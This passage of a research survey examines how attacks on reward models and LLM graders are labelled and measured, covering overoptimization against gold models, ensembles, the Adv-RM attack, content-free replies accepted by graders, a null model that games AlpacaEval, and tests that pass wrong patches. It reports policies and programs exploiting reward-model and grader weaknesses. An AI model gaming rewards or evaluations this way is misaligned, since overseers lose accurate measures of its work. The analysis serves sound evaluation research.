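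The researchers chose injuries partly because non-experts can recognize them, and in 2022 people understood stories far better than a 304-million-parameter model did. The larger this advantage in skill, the more information a human label can add to the model's own predictions. The advantage disappears for tasks in which people can't tell a good output from a bad one. Ziegler told Filan that this was a separate problem, which the project had set aside. Filan's example was a company that hires a robot as its chief executive and can't tell which of the robot's decisions will be profitable in the long run. More labelers wouldn't help much there, because they would all lack the same knowledge.

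Human labeling was slow even where it worked. The ordinary test set alone required two labels for each of its 100,033 snippets, and it revealed nine misses across four filters. For its next experiments, Redwood Research chose simple tasks that a program can check, to get results faster than contractors could provide them.

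## Reward models judged by other reward models

The labelers in the injury project read one short snippet and answered one question about it. Labelers for a reward model read two answers to the same question, often several paragraphs each, and decide which is better overall, though one may be more accurate and the other clearer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree on 60–75% of such comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

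Unlike the injury filter, a reward model also has no threshold that a labeler could check. Only differences between its scores matter, so the scores of two reward models aren't comparable until someone fixes a zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fix it in *Helping or Herding?* with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

Human comparisons are also expensive. A study needs about 2,400 comparisons to measure the share of people who prefer one system's answers to another's with a margin of error of two percentage points. A curve showing how quality changes during training needs many such measurements. Researchers have therefore often used another reward model in place of people.

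### A gold model that is right by definition

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treated the scores of one reward model, called the gold model, as ground truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. A language model, called the policy, wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs by marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers then used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Here the proxy is the target model and the gold model is the oracle.

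Nobody set out to attack the proxy, but any search for answers with high proxy scores also finds answers that the proxy overrates. The study used two kinds of search. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the policy itself, in small steps, so that its answers score higher. The researchers measured how far either method had moved from the original policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$ to the optimized one $\pi$ by the KL divergence,

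$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right],$$

which is 0 if the two policies write every answer with the same probability. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, with natural logarithms. Writing $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, they found that these curves fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

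$R$ is the average gold score, shifted so that the original policy scores 0 and scaled so that the gold scores have a variance of 1. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization improves the answers at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the improvement wears off. Both can depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$ and the RL curve at $d=e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1}$. The RL formula has an infinite slope at zero, so the researchers doubt it holds for very small distances.

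The paper shows the coefficients only in plots, so the example below uses made-up values for best-of-n, $\alpha_{\text{bon}}=0.8$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}}=0.2$.

| Answers drawn, $n$ | KL | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The average proxy score of the chosen answer can only rise as $n$ grows, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. But choosing among 60,000 answers gives lower gold scores than choosing among 10, a decline called overoptimization.

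Because the gold labels are correct by definition, careless labeling can't explain the decline, so the proxy must be the cause. The design also let Gao and colleagues test their best-of-n formula strictly. They chose it from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then checked it at $n=60{,}000$, which would hardly have been possible with human labelers.

Random errors in the proxy are not enough to produce such a curve. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each point of proxy score gained by selection then brings

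$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold score on average. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

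### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is an imperfect copy of human preference. If a proxy learns one of the gold model's errors, both models give the bad answer a high score, and the experiment records a correct ranking where people would see a successful attack. If a proxy avoids one of those errors, the experiment records a proxy failure that people would not consider a failure.

One of the paper's examples seems to show an error shared by the proxy and gold models. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles, and its gold score was 0.55. Most people would presumably choose the sponge, but both models scored the pothole higher, so by the experiment's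 definition the proxy ranked this pair correctly. The researchers warn that scores on single questions are much less regular than the averages.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their setup can't measure overoptimization caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their curves therefore show only how the proxy diverges from the gold model that labeled its training data. A developer who used them to decide when to stop optimizing for human readers would probably stop too late, because optimization also exploits any errors the proxy inherited from the gold model.

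Making the gold model larger doesn't remove this limitation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion to study how the peak gold score depends on the number of labeled pairs, $M$. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the gain in gold reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

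where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain $K$, further optimization gains nothing without more labels, and extra labels help very slowly. Between 600 and 300,000 pairs, the range of their experiments, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak scores, and one in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The evidence that growth is slow is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula. Aouad and colleagues leave testing whether human preferences follow the same law to future work.

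### Human disagreement as random noise

A gold model gives the same verdict every time, while people often disagree. Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some experiments, reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate this. They chose 25% because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. But the rate at which two people disagree differs from the rate at which each is wrong. If each labeler errs independently on a share $\epsilon$ of pairs, two of them agree with probability

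$$A=(1-\epsilon)^2+\epsilon^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \epsilon=\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

Agreement of 75% implies that about 15% of labels are wrong, and agreement of 60% implies about 28%. A noise level of 25% is therefore toward the upper end of the range for human data.

Random reversals are also fairly harmless to a reward model with enough data. If the label for a certain kind of pair is right three times out of four, the best-fitting model scores the better answer $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.1 points, higher than the worse one. The gap is smaller than with perfect labels, but the order is correct. Random reversals don't reproduce the effect of a bias that people share, such as a preference for answers that sound confident. Most of the wrong labels for pairs affected by such a bias point the same way, and the reward model learns the bias more reliably with more data. Random reversals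 also don't reproduce disagreements about indeterminate pairs, in which neither answer is better.

Aouad and colleagues used more realistic noise, in which a label was more likely to be reversed the closer the pair's two gold scores were. This reversed 33.6% of the labels, and the peak score still grew slowly with the number of pairs, though the fit was slightly looser. In both studies the noise affected only the training labels, not the gold model that scored the final answers.

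### Ensembles

Coste and colleagues added the noise to test a defense. Instead of one proxy they trained five on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. Such a group of models is called an ensemble. If $R_i$ is the score from model $i$ and $k$ the number of models, three ways of combining the scores are

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{unc}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

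The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, so an answer loses points when the models' scores for it differ, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 3, 0 and 0, and give another answer 0.8 each. The first answer wins under the mean, 1 to 0.8, but loses under the minimum, 0 to 0.8. The variance penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ gives the same result as the minimum. Both the minimum and the variance penalty stop a single faulty model from determining the outcome.

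In best-of-n experiments with up to 12,500 answers per question, the gold score did not decline under either cautious rule, but it did under the plain mean when the training labels were noisy. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small KL divergence penalty.

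If all three models in the example gave the bad answer a score of 3, each formula would also give 3. An ensemble protects against errors that its members don't share.

### What two models can prove about each other

Take a pair of answers of which one is truly better, and two reward models that each rank the pair.

| | Model B ranks the pair correctly | Model B ranks it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A ranks the pair correctly** | agreement, no error | disagreement, B is wrong |
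| **Model A ranks it wrongly** | disagreement, A is wrong | agreement, both are wrong |

Without a label, an observer can see only whether the models agree. As with Redwood Research's two injury classifiers, disagreement shows that one model is wrong but not which. If the models agree, they may both be right or both wrong.

Suppose two reward models each misrank 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of pairs and they agree on 68%, so about 6% of their shared rankings are wrong. Now suppose the models resemble each other and are both wrong on 15% of pairs. They then agree on 90% of pairs, and about 17% of their shared rankings are wrong. The similar models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a ranking is correct.

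If two models disagree on a share $D$ of pairs, their average error rate is at least $D/2$, but their outputs don't give an upper limit. The lower limit holds only if none of the pairs are indeterminate. The variance penalty also responds to differences in the size of the scores, which can occur even between models that rank every answer the same way.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data instead of gold labels to test how much the members of an ensemble differ. Reward models usually start from a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The researchers pretrained five language models from different random seeds and made five reward models from each, for a total of 25 reward models for each task and model size.

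On ordinary test pairs, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on a summarization task, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models with different pretraining picked different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining were more alike and overrated the outputs that the others scored highest, so ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining. In best-of-n sampling on the summarization task, outputs chosen by such an ensemble beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models.

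The ensembles still had weaknesses that reinforcement learning exploited, and the researchers describe five. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the preferred answers in the human data and about 8% of the rejected ones. Models trained to write high-quality summaries roughly doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false.

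The evidence that these outputs were worse is that they had moved far from anything in the preference data, in directions that the data supported only slightly or not at all. No people relabeled them. The lists are the clearest case, since nothing in the data supported preferring them. They may also be a case of partial agreement, because the paper reports the rise to about 50% for three members of the ensemble and for the ensemble as a whole.

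The choice of evaluator affected the results here too. The win rates above come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, and the researchers suspected that it shared the ensembles' errors. They therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM-2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. Ensembles still did better than single models, but PaLM-2's ratings showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse. The larger reward model had missed some of these cases, as one would expect from circular evaluation.

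This may also help explain why Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained their proxies on the gold model's labels, then used the same gold model to score the results. If the gold model overrated lists, the proxies would learn to do so too, and the gold model would score the extra lists as improvements. The two studies also differ in tasks, models and training methods, so this is only one possible reason.

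Pretraining each member separately takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work has looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM*, a 2025 study of reward models, describes several, including one whose members share a single network except for the final layer, which produces the score. These members have even more in common than those Eisenstein and colleagues found too similar, so one would expect them to share more errors.

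### An attack guided by a second reward model

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses disagreement to attack a reward model on purpose. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers $y$ to questions $x$ that score well under the target $R_1$ and badly under a second reward model $R_2$. The training maximizes

$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) \quad\text{while requiring}\quad R_1(x,y)>T(x),$$

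where $T(x)$ is the average score that an ordinary language model's answers to $x$ get from the target. The second reward model is the in-loop judge, and it has great influence, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ from 8, 10 and 12.

The first experiments used a gold model, so every result could be checked. Both $R_1$ and $R_2$ were trained on the gold model's labels. Under the strict rule, an attack succeeded if the target scored the answer above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below the average for ordinary answers. By this rule, 93% of attacks on the training questions succeeded, but only 16% did when the two reward models had equal weights. Two models can give an answer very different scores even when both scores are high, so the search must strongly favor answers that the second model scores low.

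In the same setup, disagreement indicated a bad answer only at the extreme levels that the attack had created. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 among Adv-RM's answers but −0.05, or practically none, among an ordinary language model's answers. The variance penalty in an ensemble may therefore add mostly noise when the ensemble scores ordinary answers.

### Who confirmed the attacks

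The researchers then attacked three leading reward models for which no gold model existed. An attack now counted as successful if the target scored Adv-RM's answer above another answer that a final judge preferred. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, each judged answers to 128 questions. Each saw every pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if it was the same both times. Four people judged about 50 pairs per method for each target without knowing which method had produced them. The table also includes TextFooler, the word-swap program described earlier.

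| Target | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |

The attack clearly works, since people confirmed most of Adv-RM's successes against every target. The in-loop judge was also a different model from the final judges, so its errors could not directly inflate these figures. The exact rates are less certain. The introduction claims success rates above 80% for all three targets, but none of the three judges' results show this for every target. With samples of about 50, a measured rate of 83% is consistent with a true rate of about 71% to 91%. The paper doesn't report how often the four people agreed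 with each other.

People judged 83% of the attacks on the Llama-based target successful, while Llama 405B judged 24% successful. The researchers suggest that language models may underestimate success because the attacks fool them too. This fits the results, since Llama 405B differed sharply from people on Adv-RM only when the target belonged to its own model family. But that target was also unusual in rewarding gibberish in the middle of a long text, which any judge might overlook. With only one such case, it is unclear whether the gap came from the shared model family or the type of weakness.

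Language models can also overcount an attack's successes. DeepSeek-R1 labeled two to three times as many TextFooler attacks successful as people did. By its labels alone, Adv-RM would have looked less than twice as effective as TextFooler against the Skywork model, but by the human labels it was five times as effective.

### Labels carried over in later attacks

Several attack studies from 2026 avoid needing a judge by using answers whose quality seems settled beforehand. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) start with an answer that the preference data marks as rejected and edit it for up to 512 steps. The attack succeeds when the edited answer outscores the preferred one. They describe such failures as directly testable. The scores can be tested directly, but the claim that the edited answer is still worse relies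 on the label given to the original, as in the image and word-swap attacks.

This assumption is safer for some edits and some original pairs than for others. Random misspellings will rarely improve an answer. But some of the attacks use a language model to replace words with others that are plausible in context, and such a replacement could correct a wrong number that had led people to reject the answer. One of the datasets used to train the reward models grades the strength of human preferences from 1 to 3. Where the preference was slight, a small improvement could reverse it.

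*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumption much safer. Its attack scrambles a language model's output into meaningless text and counts a success when that text scores higher than an answer written by GPT-5. Two versions of the attack succeeded 97.6% and 100% of the time against a top-ranked reward model. Readers would almost certainly prefer the GPT-5 answer, so these counts should contain almost no false successes. *HARVE*, a study from June 2026, gets its labels from the way its test set was built. Each of the 1,203 pairs matches a good answer with one that exploits a known weakness of reward models.

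### When wrongly labeled attacks become training data

Adv-RM is meant to improve reward models. After an attack, the researchers add about 1,000 new pairs to the human preference data and retrain the reward model from scratch. Each pair contains an ordinary answer, labeled as preferred, and an attack answer, labeled as rejected. Nobody reads the pairs, but they must pass two filters. The ordinary answer must have an above-average score from the target, and the two reward models must disagree about the attack answer far more than usual. In the experiment with a gold model, dropping the filter on attack answers lowered the strict success rate from 93% to 73%, so that filter probably removes many wrong labels.

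Some unsupported labels probably remain. People didn't confirm 17% of the attacks on one Nemotron model and 21% on the other. If the same held for the training pairs, around 200 of the 1,000 labels would be unsupported, because the attack answer was either better or about equally good. This estimate is rough because the retraining experiments used smaller reward models and therefore different attacks.

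These errors do more harm than random reversals at the same rate because they all favor the ordinary answer. Suppose that when exactly one answer in a pair is punctuated, people would prefer the other one 20% of the time. If the labels are correct and the reward model can't otherwise tell these pairs apart, the best fit scores the punctuated answer higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4 points. If every label favors the punctuated answer, no finite gap fits best, so training keeps widening the gap and the reward model learns that missing punctuation always makes an answer worse.

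Repeating the same attack won't reveal good answers that the retrained reward model now scores too low, because the attack only looks for bad answers with high scores. The researchers report that their attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining, but it would also stop working against a reward model that had learned to reject everything unusual. Redwood Research had a similar worry that a filter might have learned its attackers' style.

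Other results suggest that the damage was limited. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the retrained model scored 83.99, compared with 83.29 for ordinary training. Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policies worse, which the researchers attribute to the attacks being too similar to each other. That is more plausible than bad labels, because this experiment used a gold model and nearly all the attacks were real successes by the gold scores. A more direct test would be to collect good answers with the same unusual features, have people compare them with ordinary ones, and check whether retraining had lowered the good answers' scores too far.

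Tamber and colleagues use a weaker label in training. They make one small edit to a text and penalize the reward model only if the edited version scores higher than the original. This assumes that the edit hasn't improved the text, which is usually true. But if the reward model is reasonably accurate, it will give higher scores to most of the edits that really are improvements, such as the deletion of an unnecessary word, so wrong labels will be more common among the penalized edits than among all edits.

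Repeated retraining can help a great deal if the new labels are right. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of training a new proxy on fresh labels at $k$ equally spaced stages of reinforcement learning. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\,\log k.$$

The calculation assumes that the gold model labels the new answers at every stage. Adv-RM instead bases its labels on an assumption about what its attack has found. That assumption becomes less reliable as retraining removes the obvious failures, because the remaining disagreements between the target and the second reward model are more likely to be the second model's errors.

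## Test answers known in advance to be wrong

Adv-RM treated the answers it found as bad without having anyone read them. A study can avoid that assumption by using answers whose true label follows from how the researchers made them, as Zhang and colleagues did when they scrambled text into gibberish. The method is simplest for questions with one correct answer. A single punctuation mark can't solve a mathematics problem, so a model that accepts one as a solution is wrong, and nobody needs to judge the answer.

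### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across such errors by accident. They were training a policy by reinforcement learning. A second language model compared each of the policy's answers $o$ to a question $q$ with a reference answer $a^*$:

$$G(q, a^*, o) \in \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}.$$

The policy received a reward of 1 when a second model answered YES and 0 when it answered NO. In one run, the policy's answers shrank to a few words that announced a solution without giving one, but the second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept answering YES. The paper calls such models judges, but "grader" is a clearer name here because they are the target models.

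The researchers then tested graders on ten content-free replies. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were stock openings in several languages. The questions came from five datasets: school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder school mathematics (MATH), a mathematics competition (AIME), and two collections of general questions. The true label is NO for almost every question, so the share of YES verdicts is both the grader's error rate and the attack success rate. One opening is also a chemistry term and could conceivably be the right answer to a rare general question, but this can't explain rates like those in the table. The last column gives accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of graders on ordinary answers labeled by people.

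| Grader | Content-free replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.50% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 79.95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.30% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.15% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.00% |
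| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.65% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.70% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.00% |

If a grader supplies training rewards, its highest false-acceptance rate matters more than its average, because the policy can learn to use whichever reply works best. General-Verifier, a model trained for grading, rejected most of the ten replies almost every time but accepted one stock opening on 87.0% of the competition problems. The paper's text says that GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone up to 35% of the time, but its table lists 35.9% for the blank space and at most 24.4% for a punctuation mark.

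The rates also depend heavily on the grader's prompt. When Qwen2.5-72B was shown only the reply and the reference answer, without the question, its acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one of the general collections. Asking the smaller Qwen2.5-7B for step-by-step reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts raised its rate on school arithmetic from 12.8% to 87.6%. One possible explanation is that a grader that sees an easy question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the reference answer, and answers YES regardless of the reply.

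### One reply for every question

A year earlier, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that content-free replies could score highly on automatic leaderboards. They submitted a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the instruction, to AlpacaEval 2.0. On this leaderboard, GPT-4 compared each submitted reply with one from a reference model, across 805 instructions. The null model won 86.5% of the comparisons after the leaderboard's correction for length, while the best verified real model had won 57.5%. Without the correction, the null model won 76.9%. The correction was meant to stop replies from winning because they were long, but here it raised the score of a useless reply because it was short.

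The researchers did not have people compare the replies. They assumed a human reader would never prefer one that ignores the instruction, which is a safe assumption in nearly all of the 805 cases.

The winning text imitated the layout of the grading form, which made GPT-4 misidentify the replies it was comparing. An automatic search then improved the text. Constant replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. The 2025 results were very different, since graders accepted stock phrases that nobody had optimized. But the tasks also differed, because GPT-4 could choose a real reply instead in 2024, while the later graders had only a reference answer for comparison. The 2024 win rates were also measured on one 2023 version of GPT-4 and can't be assumed to hold for newer graders.

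Graders are now used to train models as well as to rank them on leaderboards. Cheating on a leaderboard has to be deliberate, but a policy in training can drift toward content-free replies without anyone intending it.

In some tasks, however, an empty reply is correct. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests software agents on customer requests. Some of its airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged booking. A program checks only the final state of the bookings, so an agent that does nothing passes these tasks. The do-nothing agent scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The program's check was accurate, but passing it didn't show that the agent had understood the ticket rules.

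### Why the rate doesn't carry over to plausible answers

A program that always answers NO would get a perfect score on content-free replies, so a good score on them does not show that a model judges ordinary answers well. Qwen2.5-72B accepted two thirds of the content-free replies but was right about 94.30% of ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-7B accepted far fewer content-free replies but was right about only 89.05% of ordinary answers. The smallest model in the family, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest acceptance rate, but its agreement with people on ordinary answers was only 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance.

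Let $c$ be the share of content-free replies among all the wrong answers that a grader sees, $a_0$ its acceptance rate on those, and $a_1$ its acceptance rate on other wrong answers. Its overall rate of false acceptance is

$$a = c\,a_0 + (1-c)\,a_1.$$

The experiment measures $a_0$ almost exactly. Ordinary test sets contain hardly any content-free replies, so $c$ is close to 0 and the overall rate depends on $a_1$, which the experiment doesn't measure. But $c$ can rise toward 1 during training, because a policy that earns rewards for content-free replies writes more of them. A grader with a good record on ordinary answers then has an error rate near $a_0$. This presumably happened in the run that led to the study.

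A low $a_0$ does not guarantee a low $a_1$ either. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 marked wrong solutions to olympiad mathematics problems as correct about as often as they did right ones. These solutions came from language models and had plenty of content.

### Retraining on answers cut short

Zhao and colleagues also trained a grader on examples whose labels were known by construction. They drew 20,000 questions from an existing training set, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labeled it NO. They trained the grader, Master-RM-7B, on these examples together with the original 160,000.

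Multi-sub RM is a good comparison because it started from the same language model and was trained on the original 160,000 examples alone. It accepted 1.1% of content-free replies, compared with 0.1% for Master-RM-7B and 12.6% for the original model, Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the total reduction therefore seems to come from ordinary training as a grader, although Qwen2.5-7B was also given a different prompt. Nearly all of the further drop from 1.1% to 0.1% came from one of the general collections, since Multi-sub RM already rejected almost everything on the other four datasets.

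The new examples did have some effect beyond the sentences in them. They were all sentences, and none of the ten test replies was among them, yet the grader's acceptance of the blank space on that general collection fell from 11.5% to 0.1%. The grader learned to reject the family without its accuracy on ordinary answers clearly improving or worsening. Accuracy went from 95.00% to 94.45% on VerifyBench and from 82.50% to 84.40% on its harder version.

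The labels on the 20,000 examples are less reliable than those on the test replies. A first sentence usually only introduces the problem, but it may already answer a short factual question, in which case the label NO is wrong. Asking for step-by-step answers makes this less likely. The paper doesn't report how often it happened.

### Planting an error in a correct solution

Researchers can create wrong answers that look right by planting an error in a correct solution. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of how language models reason about software vulnerabilities, does this because no ground-truth labels exist for errors in a model's reasoning.

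Suppose a question asks for the area of a square with sides of 5 cm. The correct solution multiplies 5 by 5 and gets 25. A researcher replaces the rule with the perimeter rule, "the area is four times the side", and the solution now gives 20. A grader that accepts it has made an error. If the sides are 4 cm, however, the false rule gives 16, which is also the correct area. A grader that checks the reasoning should still reject the solution, but one that checks only the final answer should accept it. If a study tests the second kind of grader and labels every altered solution wrong, it will count this correct acceptance as a successful attack.

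Recomputing the final answer after each alteration would catch this case, but it doesn't help when the planted "error" is not an error. *PRMBench* (2025), a test for reward models that score each step of a solution, has a language model introduce several types of flaw. One type is redundancy, where a chain from A to B is rerouted through an unnecessary step C. The instructions call for reasoning that "appears plausible but is incorrect", but they also define a redundant step as one that can be removed without affecting the correctness of the solution. A reward model that accepts such a step has missed only an inefficiency. According to *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), the test has 83,456 step labels, and people checked only a subset of the data.

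A good design also shows the grader the solution without the planted error. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, planted one defect in each of 120 clean solutions. Half of the defects changed one digit, and the other half misstated a rule or formula without changing any digit. A grader got credit only if it flagged the altered step and did not flag the same step in its original form, so a grader that flagged everything would have scored zero. The four language models in the study flagged at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors.

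Detection rates for planted errors can be badly misleading unless the same answers are also tested without the errors. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it scores as doubtful. Where detection relied on a language model, the system withheld 70–90% of the answers with planted errors, but also between a third and two fifths of the same answers in unaltered form. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers it had produced by itself, not much more than its rate for unaltered answers labeled correct.

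Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones in a study of hardware design as well. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve language models review two versions of each of 42 circuit designs, one with a natural bug, which a language model had made while writing the code, and one with a planted bug. The reviewers missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). A planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a natural one sits in code that a model generated to look right. The reviewers more often erred by rejecting correct designs, which they did about 22% of the time. A test made up only of planted errors can't detect this.

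Detection rates also depend on the type of error. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), six models detected 70–94% of planted contradictions but only 30–68% of planted omissions. If a grader catches 90% of contradictions and 40% of omissions, it catches 65% of an equal mixture and 50% of a mixture with four omissions to every contradiction. The measured detection rate therefore depends partly on the mixture the researcher chooses. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in scientific papers, with equal numbers in each category. It states that its most important limitation is that it is unknown how well these errors match natural ones, and it acknowledges that a few of them may not be errors.

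### Test suites that pass wrong programs

A program can supply the reference label when it can check the outcome of the task. In SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, a model writes a patch (a change to an existing project's code) that must pass a set of tests. A reward model that gives a high score to a patch that fails the tests has apparently made an error, though this depends on whether the tests are correct.

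*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a popular tool for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official solution converts the password to text first. The tests tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed, although they would fail if the password were a number. A reward model that accepted one of these patches would be wrong, but a study that relied on the tests would record no error, so the case would be a missed success.

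To find out how common this is, Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had already screened. Of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. An earlier audit, *UTBoost* (2025), had found only 169 wrong patches in the same benchmark, and its tests lowered that agent's score by one point. The number of checker errors found therefore depends heavily on how thorough the audit is.

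The stronger tests can be wrong as well. Language models wrote them, and three language models voted on whether an altered patch was equivalent to the official one, so some of the 2,184 patches may be correct. Even the Django example is debatable, because the paper's summary of the request doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers.

Tests that demand more than the task states make the opposite error and reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is affected.

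False rejections are especially damaging to an attack study. Suppose that 10% of the patches that fail the tests are correct, and that a reward model accepts 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 failing patches, it accepts 90 correct and 90 wrong ones, so half of the apparent attack successes are false. If a better reward model accepts only 1% of the wrong patches, there are 9 real successes and 90 false ones. As with the improving filter, the share of false successes rises as the model improves, but here the labeling errors come from a program.

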